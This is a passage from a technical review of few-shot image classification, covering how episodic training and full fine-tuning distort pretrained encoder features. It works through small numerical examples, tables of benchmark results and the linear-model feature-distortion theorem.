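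Take an episode with two classes and embeddings of only two numbers. The class averages are c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), and a query from class 1 has the embedding q = (0.6, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 to c₁ and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 to c₂. The probability of class 1 is therefore

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{-0.41}}{e^{-0.41}+e^{-0.61}} \approx 0.55$$

The prediction is right, but only just. The gradient of the loss with respect to the query's embedding is

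$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = 2(1-p_1)(c_2-c_1) \approx 0.90\times(-1,\,1)$$

Training moves the query against the gradient, in the direction (1, −1), which points from c₂ to c₁. If the averages stay fixed, a step of 0.1 times the gradient takes the query to (0.69, 0.41) and raises the probability to 0.64.

Suppose each embedding also has a third number, which reflects the shape of an aircraft's wingtips, and both class averages have the same value for it. Whatever the query's own value, it adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out of the probability, so the gradient with respect to that number is zero. The number can still change, because the encoder computes all three with mostly the same weights. Updates that improve the first two will disturb the third, and the loss doesn't penalize this.

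Training can also remove such a distinction directly. ImageNet has a single class for airliners, so in a 1-shot episode the support image may show a Boeing and the query an Airbus. Any difference between their wingtips moves the query away from its own class, and the encoder can lower the loss by giving the two aircraft more similar embeddings. This helps to tell airliners from buses but hurts on the Aircraft benchmark, which requires telling airliners apart. The loss depends only on how well the training classes separate, not on whether other distinctions are kept. Those distinctions can still survive or even improve, as they did when Hu and colleagues' training on ImageNet alone raised CLIP's accuracy on Aircraft.

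*CrossTransformers* (2020) measured this narrowing in an encoder after ProtoNet training on 712 classes. The test images all showed devices, which were absent from the training classes. The paper found each test image's nine nearest neighbours among images from the training and test classes. For 55.3% of test images, two or more neighbours came from the same training class, while only 34.1% had even one neighbour from their own class. When half of the training episodes required the encoder to match altered copies of the same image, the first figure fell to 43.3% and the second rose to 48.8%. Those episodes train the encoder to keep details that class labels ignore, so the improvement supports the explanation above, although much of the problem remained.

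### Accuracy rises, then falls

If training gradually discards useful distinctions, accuracy on new classes should eventually decline. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning* when they reproduced Meta-Baseline, which first trains a network to classify all the training classes and then continues with ProtoNet-style episodes on the same classes. They used a ResNet-12, a small convolutional network, whose accuracy on the validation classes of miniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet rose for a few epochs of episodic training and then declined. On miniImageNet, its final accuracy was lower than that of a ProtoNet trained without the classification stage. The decline remained when they tried several other distance measures.

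Jiang and colleagues also froze the encoder at points during episodic training, refitted the original classification head on top and tested it on ordinary classification. Accuracy rose and fell in much the same way, so the episodes were eroding an ability the network already had. One explanation, which they repeat from earlier work, is that classifying all the classes at once produces embeddings that transfer better to new classes, while episodes make the network better at the small tasks themselves.

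Episodic training did help in some cases. In the published Meta-Baseline results, accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 58.9% to 63.2% at 1-shot and from 77.8% to 79.3% at 5-shot. On tiered-ImageNet, which has many more training classes, 5-shot accuracy stayed at 83.7%. The benefit also depended on the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Jiang and colleagues started from five checkpoints near the end of classification training, and the change in 5-shot accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

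One method adds the gradient of the ordinary classification loss to each episodic update. On miniImageNet, its validation accuracy levelled off after about 40 epochs instead of falling, and its 5-shot accuracy on the test classes reached 81.0%. Keeping a broader objective in the loss seems to prevent the decline, though the final gain over Meta-Baseline was under two percentage points.

In *Repurposing Pretrained Models for Robust Out-of-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Kwon, Na and colleagues (2021) also measured how overtraining affects accuracy on other image collections. They trained on miniImageNet for 150,000 iterations with MAML, which uses episodes to find starting weights from which a few gradient steps on the support images produce a good classifier. They then compared the last checkpoint with the one at iteration 57,200, which had the best validation accuracy. The table gives 5-way 5-shot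 accuracy in per cent, at the best step size for each.

| Test images | Iteration 57,200 | Iteration 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | 62.5 | 58.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 50.7 | 46.8 |
| Flowers | 70.6 | 66.3 |
| Traffic signs | 72.5 | 67.8 |

Extra training lowered accuracy by four to five points on every dataset. Accuracy fell about as much on miniImageNet's own test classes as on the other datasets, so the network got worse at new classes in general rather than trading accuracy on unfamiliar images for accuracy on familiar ones.

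Both networks were first trained on the benchmark's own images, not on broad data like CLIP's, and most of what they lost had come from that earlier training. The curves therefore support the mechanism but don't show how quickly or how far CLIP would decline.

### Images, classes and domains

Overfitting usually means fitting the particular training images, and testing on new images of the same classes reveals it. That test can miss overfitting to the classes themselves. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work in which, as Meta-Baseline's episodic training continued, accuracy rose on new images of the training classes but fell on new classes.

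An encoder can also overfit to a domain, becoming better at new classes from the collection it trained on but worse at images that look different. *LAVA* (2022) distinguishes class collapse, in which most of an image's nearest neighbours belong to one training class, from domain collapse, and reports both on images from other collections. Its encoder was trained by ordinary classification on 712 ImageNet classes, so episodic training is not the only possible cause.

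Standard few-shot benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting overfitting to a domain because their validation and training classes come from the same collection. If training adapts an encoder to photographs of ordinary objects at the expense of satellite images, validation accuracy still rises, because the validation classes are also photographs of ordinary objects, and the researcher keeps training. Early stopping, which Fifty and colleagues and Hu and colleagues relied on, can only protect against losses that are measurable on the validation images.

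Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured the benefit of training and testing on the same image collection. They tested three episodic methods, including ProtoNet, on eight collections covering photographs, handwriting, historical symbols, music notation and medical scans. Their baseline was a network that learned only from the support images of each test episode. Training beforehand on other classes from the test collection raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over this baseline, while training on a different collection raised it by 23.75 points. The difference of 9.66 points estimates how far the usual benchmarks overstate performance for someone who has no large labelled set resembling their own images.

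The advantage was only 2.0 points on miniImageNet and 3.0 on CIFAR-FS, but much larger on the handwriting and music collections. Training on a different collection could also work better. In 20-way 5-shot episodes on Omniglot, training on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7%, while training on other collections gave between 45.5% and 72.6%.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used small networks rather than a foundation encoder (one with broad pretraining, such as CLIP or DINO), and they resized every image to 40 by 40 pixels. Almost any training helps such small networks, so the study measures the value of similar training data but cannot measure what a pretrained encoder loses in further training.

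Even a validation set with unfamiliar images may not solve the problem. *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (2022) trained MAML, ProtoNet and a related method called Matching Networks on miniImageNet and on birds, then tracked their accuracy on the varied image collections in Meta-Dataset. Accuracy peaked very early on some collections and close to the validation peak on others. No single stopping point suits all of them, so a researcher who adds satellite images to the validation set may still stop at the wrong time for sketches. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (2021) similarly argues that the saved checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy may not be the best for a different kind of image. Alternatives include the checkpoint with the lowest training loss.

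Recent papers call overfitting to a domain "meta-overfitting", but their tests for it can involve little change of domain. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) tests for it by training on miniImageNet and testing on tiered-ImageNet, birds and cars. MiniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet both come from ImageNet, and Galan-Cuenca and colleagues describe this kind of pair as unlikely to involve a real change of domain.

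### Episodic training against ordinary transfer

The alternative to episodic training is transfer learning, which trains a network on a large dataset with a standard objective and then fine-tunes it on the labelled images of each new task. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) tested both approaches on Meta-Dataset and on VTAB, a set of varied tasks with 1,000 labelled training images each. The transfer method, Big Transfer, had the highest average on Meta-Dataset even when pretrained only on ImageNet. Episodic methods trained on Meta-Dataset's collections did poorly on VTAB, whose tasks differ more from the training episodes.

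Part of this gap comes from scale. The largest Big Transfer model was a wide 101-layer network trained on 300 million images, while ProtoNet used an 18-layer network. Large networks are awkward to train on episodes because the whole support set has to go through the network together. Big Transfer, unlike ProtoNet, also adapts its weights to each new task. But on Omniglot and QuickDraw's sketches, the largest transfer model did no better than its much smaller competitors.

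Hu and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022. Their pipeline trains a pretrained encoder on ProtoNet episodes, then fine-tunes it on the support images of each new task. Fine-tuning uses altered copies of the support images as queries and updates the whole encoder for 50 steps. Each task starts from the same saved weights, so anything the encoder forgets while adapting to one task doesn't carry over to the next.

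The table shows their results, in per cent, on Meta-Dataset with a small DINO vision transformer. The first eight rows are the collections used for training, but no test class appears in training.

| Test images | DINO, untouched | Episodes on ImageNet | ImageNet, then fine-tuned | Episodes on eight collections | Eight, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
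| Omniglot | 54.3 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Aircraft | 62.2 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| CUB | 85.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Textures | 83.7 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| QuickDraw | 60.6 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Fungi | 56.3 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Flowers | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Traffic signs | 53.7 | 54.2 | 88.3 | 54.4 | 88.9 |
| MSCOCO | 54.6 | 57.4 | 62.6 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
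| Average | 67.9 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 |

Training on ImageNet episodes alone added half a point on average and changed no collection's score by more than three points. This DINO encoder had already learned from ImageNet's images, so more training on them probably did little to improve or damage it.

Training on episodes from all eight collections raised accuracy by 10.7 points overall. Accuracy on new classes from those collections rose by about 13 points on average, but it rose by only 1.6 on traffic signs and MSCOCO, which the encoder had not trained on. Someone who validated only on new classes from the training collections would conclude that the encoder had become much better at few-shot learning in general, when it had mostly improved on characters, aircraft, sketches and fungi.

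Fine-tuning on the support images had the opposite pattern. It raised accuracy on traffic signs from 54% to about 88% under both training schemes, and it helped Omniglot and Aircraft greatly when the episodes had come only from ImageNet. The encoder learned something new from the support images rather than just recovering what the episodes had removed, since DINO scored only 53.7% on traffic signs before any fine-tuning. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small networks, where adapting to the support images added 7.69 points after training on a different collection and 1.37 after training on the same one.

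Fine-tuning needs care with the learning rate. Hu and colleagues chose a rate for each collection using five extra tasks. Zero was one of the options, which may explain why some scores in the table are identical before and after fine-tuning. When they used a rate of 0.01 for every collection, the average for the encoder trained on eight collections fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. All the runs started from an episodically trained encoder, so they don't show whether fine-tuning DINO directly would have worked as well.

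Later work has tried to get similar gains without changing the encoder. In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) fit a specialised head to each task's support images, on top of a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet. On an extended version of Meta-Dataset, this method's accuracy was highly competitive with that of methods that fine-tune part of the encoder, and adapting it took much less compute.

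### Episodic training on top of a frozen encoder

Episodic training can still overfit the layers trained on top of a frozen encoder, as happened with SNAIL and GPICL. Karania and Maul tested this in September 2026 in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*. They froze a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained two-layer transformer heads, with about 3.5 million weights each, on miniImageNet episodes. One head adjusts the support embeddings before ProtoNet averages them. Their main model, the joint head, processes the query together with the support embeddings. They trained each head with five random seeds and tested on birds (CUB), satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and skin lesions (ISIC). The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

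| Test images | Shots | ProtoNet, no training | Support-only head | Joint head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 5 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| EuroSAT | 5 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| ISIC | 5 | 38.9 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| CUB | 1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| EuroSAT | 1 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| ISIC | 1 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 28.2 |

At 5-shot, untrained ProtoNet had the highest mean on all three datasets. It led the joint head by at most 0.7 points, and the 95% intervals for the difference all include zero, so the two may be equally good. The support-only head trailed ProtoNet by more than a point on EuroSAT and ISIC, a gap much larger than its variation between runs. At 1-shot, the joint head beat ProtoNet on CUB and EuroSAT, by 2.1 points on EuroSAT, but did slightly worse on ISIC, and all three intervals exclude zero. Episodic training seems most useful when a single support image gives an unreliable class average.

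Karania and Maul kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on miniImageNet's validation classes. That accuracy was probably a weak guide to which checkpoint would do best on satellite photographs. In their 5-shot runs, both heads and plain ProtoNet scored between 98.3% and 98.4% on other held-out miniImageNet classes, which leaves little room for checkpoints to differ. They also tried altering the appearance of half of the training episodes to imitate new domains, but found no evidence that this helped.

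The choice of similarity measure mattered far more than the head. When Karania and Maul trained the joint head with cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, its 5-shot accuracy on EuroSAT averaged 53.4%, compared with 78.7% for cosine similarity on untouched embeddings. Accuracy was 25 points lower even though the head was small and the encoder never changed. A head trained with Euclidean distance and switched to cosine only for testing reached 82.0%, so the damage seems to have come mainly from training with cosine. Karania and Maul warn against extending this result to cosine methods in general, since other settings might have prevented the loss.

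Freezing works less well when the encoder's pretraining was much narrower than CLIP's. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) trained an 18-layer network from scratch on 60 miniImageNet classes, then introduced bird species twenty at a time, with five images of each. Methods that froze the encoder after the first 60 classes lost substantial accuracy because its embeddings could not adapt to the birds. The paper's method, which keeps updating the encoder within limits, avoided this failure.

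## A mathematical account of feature distortion

The data, learning rate and classifier all vary between studies of CLIP, so these experiments can't easily isolate what further training does to an embedding space. Kumar and colleagues instead studied a network simple enough for exact proofs. They showed that, under mild conditions, full fine-tuning with a new head makes errors on inputs unlike the training data even when it starts from a perfect encoder, while linear probing makes none.

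### The model

An input x is a list of d numbers. The encoder is a matrix B that turns x into an embedding Bx of k numbers, and the head is a list v of k weights. The prediction is a single number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The network is linear, without the nonlinear steps of a real encoder, and its task is regression, predicting a number rather than a class. The correct output for an input x is v⋆ᵀB⋆x, where B⋆ is an ideal encoder and v⋆ is its head. Multiplying them gives a single vector of d weights, w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆, that is correct for every input.

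Pretraining gives an encoder B₀ within distance ε of B⋆. This distance ignores rotations of the embedding space, since a head can compensate for them. Both encoders have orthonormal rows, which fixes the scale of the embeddings.

The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, with correct outputs Y, and the loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². The training inputs span only an m-dimensional subspace S, while inputs of a different kind lie partly outside it. Kumar and colleagues suggest d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100 as rough values. They train with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, so a high learning rate can't cause any damage.

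Linear probing trains v and leaves the encoder at B₀. Full fine-tuning trains both, with v starting at zero or at random values.

### Why only some directions move

The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0. The gradient multiplied by u is therefore zero, and the embedding Bu keeps its pretrained value throughout training. Embeddings of directions inside S, the span of the training inputs, can change. A typical test input has components both inside and outside S, so fine-tuning changes one part of its embedding and leaves the other at its pretrained value. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

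Uneven movement is harmful because the same head v has to work both inside and outside S. If training doubles the encoder only inside S, no single v can compensate, whereas halving v would exactly cancel a doubling of the whole encoder.

The head and the encoder also can't move independently. Write g for Xᵀ(XBᵀv − Y). Gradient flow changes v at the rate −2Bg and B at the rate −2vgᵀ, so vvᵀ and BBᵀ both change at the rate −2(Bgvᵀ + vgᵀBᵀ). Their difference therefore stays constant:

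$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top$$

Earlier work on two-layer linear networks established this identity. In fine-tuning, it means that a head that starts with the wrong weights can't reach the right ones unless the encoder changes too.

### A two-dimensional example

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional drawing, and a similar case can be worked out in numbers. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and pretraining has found them exactly, so the encoder is also (0.8, 0.6) and the ideal head is v = 1. All training inputs lie on the first axis. The correct output is 0.8 for the input (1, 0) and 0.6 for the input (0, 1), which the network never trains on.

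Linear probing looks for the v that makes 0.8v equal 0.8. It finds v = 1, which is also right on the second axis.

Full fine-tuning changes v and the encoder's first number, b₁, while the second number stays at 0.6. The conserved quantity reduces to v² − b₁². If v starts at 0, this stays at −0.64 throughout training. Training ends when vb₁ = 0.8, and the only positive solution to both equations is v ≈ 0.736 and b₁ ≈ 1.087. The network then fits the training axis exactly, but it predicts 0.736 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 for the input (0, 1). The table shows the results from other starting points.

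| Starting head | Final v | Final encoder | Prediction for (0, 1), correct value 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.736 | (1.087, 0.6) | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.882 | (0.425, 0.6) | 1.13 |
| −1 | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.60 |

Fine-tuning from v = 1 changes nothing, because the error is already zero. This is why training a linear probe before fine-tuning can protect a good encoder. Kumar and colleagues prove that this protection is complete when the pretrained features are perfect.

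### The main theorem

Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives a lower limit on the out-of-domain error L_ood of full fine-tuning at every time t during training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If they barely extend outside the training span, mistakes there cost little.
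- cos θ_max(R₀, S^⊥) concerns the angle between R₀, the directions that the encoder responds to, and S^⊥, the directions that the training data miss. It is zero if the encoder responds to some direction lying wholly inside the training span. In the example it is 0.6.
- φ measures how badly the head starts out. Its square is |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|, which is usually large for a head that starts at zero or at random values.
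- ε is the error in the pretrained encoder.

The proof assumes that the network does well everywhere at some moment during fine-tuning and works out what this implies about the starting head. Outside the training span, the embeddings still have their pretrained values, so the network can be accurate there only if v is close to v⋆. If v is close to v⋆ and the predictions are accurate, then Bᵀv⋆ must be close to w⋆, as it was before training. Multiplying the conserved quantity by v⋆ on both sides gives

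$$(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2 - \lVert B_0^\top v_\star\rVert^2 = (v\cdot v_\star)^2 - \lVert B^\top v_\star\rVert^2$$

The two encoder terms nearly cancel, so v₀·v⋆ must have been about the right size from the start. If the head started far from this, the network can't have done well everywhere at any point in training.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the error, so a bound of zero doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the last row of the table, φ is zero because squaring removes the sign, yet the prediction on the second axis is completely wrong. The proof also drops constant factors, so the formula is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it. For the example that starts from v = 0, the formula gives 0.15 and the actual error is 0.16, but they are probably this close by luck.

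The guarantee covers only some directions outside the training span. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest in the formula, which would imply an error in every such direction.

### When linear probing wins and when fine-tuning wins

Kumar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on linear probing's out-of-domain error. The bound is proportional to ε and to the size of w⋆, and it grows when the training data contain little information about some of the encoder's directions. As the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, linear probing's error shrinks to zero while full fine-tuning's does not. The ratio of linear probing's error to fine-tuning's therefore tends to zero, even if fine-tuning stops at the best possible moment.

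The result reverses for in-domain inputs. If no head on B₀ can reproduce the true weights, a linear probe has some error even on inputs like the training data. Full fine-tuning can adjust the encoder to fit the training data perfectly, so it almost surely has lower in-domain error when training converges. The two-dimensional example is too small to show this, because a single number v can always fit a single training direction.

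The same setup can show how an imperfect encoder behaves out-of-domain. Suppose that pretraining had found (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Linear probing needs v = 1.33 to fit the training axis, and it then predicts 1.07 on the second axis, where the answer is 0.60. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 ends at v = 0.8 with the encoder at (1, 0.8), and predicts 0.64. The shift caused by fine-tuning happens to cancel most of the encoder's original error. If the encoder errs in the opposite direction, at (0.96, 0.28), the shift increases the error, and fine-tuning predicts 0.19 where linear probing predicts 0.23.

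ε enters the theorem with a minus sign because this cancellation is possible. Kumar and colleagues considered it very unlikely and hoped that later work could formally rule it out. Their experiments show that the quality of the encoder matters. With an older pretrained encoder that was 10 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 71% to 66% on unfamiliar kinds of animals.

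Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, calculate how much a mismatched frozen encoder costs. Their network is also linear. It first learns one set of true weights perfectly, from unlimited data, and then has to learn a second set at an angle θ to the first from n noisy examples. Both sets have length one. If only the last layer trains, the expected error is

$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2}$$

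where σ² is the variance of the noise. More data shrink the second term but not the first. At an angle of 30 degrees, the error can never fall below 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.04 and half as many examples as input dimensions, training a network from scratch gives an error of 0.54, so the frozen encoder is clearly better. With twice as many examples as dimensions, training from scratch gives 0.04 and the frozen encoder is much worse.

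Pretraining in this model leaves the encoder with a single useful direction, far fewer than CLIP learns. The calculation therefore exaggerates how easily a new task falls outside the encoder's abilities. But it matches the poor results of frozen CLIP on chest X-rays, which better classifiers on top could not fix. Tahir and colleagues also prove that standard measures of distance between two datasets need not predict whether transfer will work, because the outcome depends on which features pretraining produced.

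### Early stopping

Stopping fine-tuning early cannot remove the error in the linear model, because the theorem's lower limit on that error holds at every moment. In the example that starts from v = 0, the head rises steadily towards 0.736, and the prediction on the second axis rises with it from 0 to 0.44. That prediction would be correct only at v = 1, where the conserved quantity would force b₁ up to 1.28 and the network would predict 1.28 on the training axis instead of 0.8.

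Kumar and colleagues checked this prediction on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate according to accuracy on the shifted test images themselves, which would not be possible in practice. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% accuracy over ten distribution shifts, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

Early stopping is useful in a different model, which Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Their network multiplies each input number by its own pair of weights, one per layer. Only a few of the inputs matter for the new task, pretraining has already found some of them, and the training outputs contain noise. Given enough data and a strong enough signal, the network keeps the relevant inputs it already uses during fine-tuning, corrects any that have the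 wrong sign and adds the missing ones before it starts to use any new irrelevant input. Stopping at the right time therefore avoids fitting the noise.

The two results don't conflict. Kumar and colleagues' data have no noise to overfit, and the damage comes from a new head that starts out misaligned. Declèves and colleagues keep the whole pretrained predictor, including its last layer, and their new task depends on only a few inputs. If pretraining wrongly marked an input as relevant, the network can keep relying on it even with early stopping. Early stopping may therefore help against noisy labels without repairing the damage a misaligned head does to the encoder.

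### From linear regression to real encoders

Several assumptions of the theorem are hard to match to a real encoder. One is that the training inputs do not span the whole input space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training images could span every direction in pixel space, and the theorem would not apply. Kumar and colleagues suggest a different reading based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as linear in its weights near their starting values. The number of input dimensions then corresponds to the number of weights, which for a large encoder is usually much greater than the number of training images. They left this extension to future work.

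A small training set makes the theory's assumption about the span easier to meet, but it also makes the limited span a bigger problem for the user. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same gradient argument in *FACT* to fine-tuning on a few selected images, though they acknowledge that the linear analysis is a simplification. The theory allows fine-tuning to do worse in-domain too if there are too few images to span that domain. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which linear probing sometimes did better with very few images per class, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 per class.

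Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, carried out the extension to the neural tangent kernel, and to classification. They approximate fine-tuning by one pass through the data, after which the embedding φ(x) of an input x has changed by

$$\phi(x)-\phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the head's starting weights, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label of training example i and the predicted probabilities. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much an update that moves the embedding of xᵢ also moves that of x. For a linear encoder, it is zero whenever x is orthogonal to xᵢ, which recovers Kumar and colleagues' result that embeddings outside the training span stay fixed. In a nonlinear network, different images share most of the weights, so the kernel is rarely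 exactly zero. Embeddings of unfamiliar images therefore move too, and distortion depends on how much more some embeddings move than others.

In the formula, the size of the head also matters, not only its accuracy. The embeddings change in proportion to V₀, while the part of the output that depends on them changes with the square of V₀, so a larger head can correct the same output error with less change to the encoder. Similarly, in the two-dimensional model, b₁ has to move by about e·v/(v² + b₁²) to close a small gap e in the output, and this amount shrinks as v grows beyond b₁. Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing enlarges the head considerably, because the classification loss can usually keep falling as the head's weights grow. This is a second reason why probing before fine-tuning preserves an encoder. Their experiments support the mechanism in a language model but did not test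 it on images.

*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the pretrained encoder is nearly ideal. It shows that the average distance embeddings move during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average gap between labels and predictions at the start. The bound is loose and relies on approximations, but it suggests that fully protecting the pretrained features is unrealistic. A classifier's probabilities never reach exactly 100%, and a linear probe often can't fit its training images perfectly, so some error remains to change the encoder.

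They also question whether the encoder should be completely protected. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on STL, validation accuracy was highest if they stopped training the head before it converged. The validation images came from the same collection as the training images, and Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts that some adaptation helps in that case. The result doesn't show how much the extra change to the encoder hurts accuracy on other data.

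### ProtoNet has no separate head

The theorem relies on a head that starts out misaligned. ProtoNet has none, since its class averages come from the encoder itself.

Part of the analysis also holds for ProtoNet with a linear encoder B. The score for class k is −‖B(q − x̄_k)‖², where q is the query image and x̄_k is the average of the class's support images. The gradient with respect to B is a sum of terms that each end in (q − x̄_k)ᵀ, so it is zero in any direction orthogonal to all the training images. However many episodes the encoder trains on, training changes only how it embeds the part of an image that lies in the span of the training images.

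The rest of the analysis has no equivalent for ProtoNet, which has no head v and therefore no starting misalignment φ or conserved quantity tying the head to the encoder. Fine-tuning also affects out-of-domain accuracy quite differently. If test images differed from each other only in directions outside the training span, a linear encoder would keep all the distances between them, and ProtoNet would classify them exactly as before. In Kumar and colleagues' setting, fine-tuning fails in these directions.

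Uneven change can still hurt ProtoNet when test images differ both inside and outside the span. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and training triples the first, because that coordinate separates the training classes. In a 1-shot episode, the support image for aircraft type A is at (0.5, 0), the one for type B is at (0, 1), and a query of type B is at (0.5, 0.9). Before training, the squared distance from the query is 0.81 to A and 0.26 to B, so ProtoNet classifies the query correctly. After training, the squared distance is still 0.81 to A but rises to 2.26 to B, so ProtoNet picks A.

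The second number, which separates the two types, hasn't changed. Stretching of this kind could explain the losses on birds and aircraft in Fifty and colleagues' experiment without the encoder losing any information, though their accuracy scores can't confirm this. The theorem doesn't cover MetaOpt either, since it too has no head that lasts between episodes.

The model of Schiesser and colleagues comes closer to the theorem's setting because it has a new transformer on top of the encoder. Freezing the encoder at first helped, as one would expect if a poorly aligned upper network disturbs the encoder, although their test images resembled the training images.

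### The relative scale of encoder and head

Kumar and colleagues give the encoder's rows length one, so their theorem does not show the effect of the encoder's scale. In the two-dimensional example, an encoder of (8, 6) with an ideal head of 0.1 and an encoder of (0.08, 0.06) with an ideal head of 10 both make the same predictions as the original. A linear probe is right on the second axis in all three cases, but full fine-tuning from v = 0 gives very different results across the three.

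| Starting encoder | Final b₁ | Prediction for (0, 1), correct value 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 8.0006 | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.087 | 0.44 |
| (0.08, 0.06) | 0.896 | 0.05 |

If the encoder's weights are large, the head needs only tiny weights, so it can reach the right value with almost no change to the encoder. Small encoder weights must grow, and they can do so only along the training axis. This is one reason a new head doesn't always do damage. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) cites earlier work in which small starting weights in the head left the encoder nearly unchanged, but notes that, more generally, full fine-tuning can rotate the encoder towards new directions.

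Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyze how scale affects learning on the new task. They use diagonal linear networks like those of Declèves and colleagues, in which each input number acts as one feature. The network learns a pretraining task, the experimenter resets its last layer to a fixed size, and the network trains on a second task until it fits the data perfectly. Many solutions fit perfectly, and training picks the one that minimizes a certain penalty. They derive this penalty exactly and find that it depends on the overall size of the weights before pretraining, the balance between the two layers, and the size of the reset last layer. The first two still affect the penalty after pretraining because gradient flow conserves certain combinations of the weights throughout pretraining.

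The penalty has two important properties. One is whether it favours solutions that use few features. The other is whether it makes features cheaper to use if they were important in pretraining. Researchers call training "rich" when the network learns a few task-specific features and "lazy" when it behaves almost as if its features were fixed. This gives four regimes:

| Regime | Scales that lead to it | Suitable new task |
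|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | first layer much smaller than the last before pretraining, last layer reset to near zero | uses a few features that pretraining did not |
| Lazy, uses pretraining | small weights overall, first layer larger than the last | uses the same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | very large weights overall, or a very large reset last layer | none in particular, since pretraining gives no advantage |
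| Rich, uses pretraining | intermediate balance between layers | uses some of the pretrained features |

No choice of scales gives both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest dependence on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues measure the first from 1 (strongest) to 2 (none) and the second from −1 (strongest) to 0 (none). They prove that the sum is always between 1 and 2, which rules out 1 and −1 together, so the fourth regime is a compromise. Linear probing most resembles the lazy regime that uses pretraining, and that regime works best when the pretrained features are exactly the ones needed.

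One experiment tested the predictions on an 18-layer network, pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random splits. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new classes, while larger weights throughout the network reduced it. Resetting the head to smaller weights helped at intermediate amounts of data. The ranking of the layer scales was not always consistent, and the experiment did not control how many features the old and new classes shared.

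All of these measurements concern the new task. A regime that learns the last two classes well by replacing pretrained features could still lose accuracy on the other 98, and Anguita and colleagues leave the effect of one task on another in continual learning to future work.

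## Accuracy on the same classes in new kinds of images

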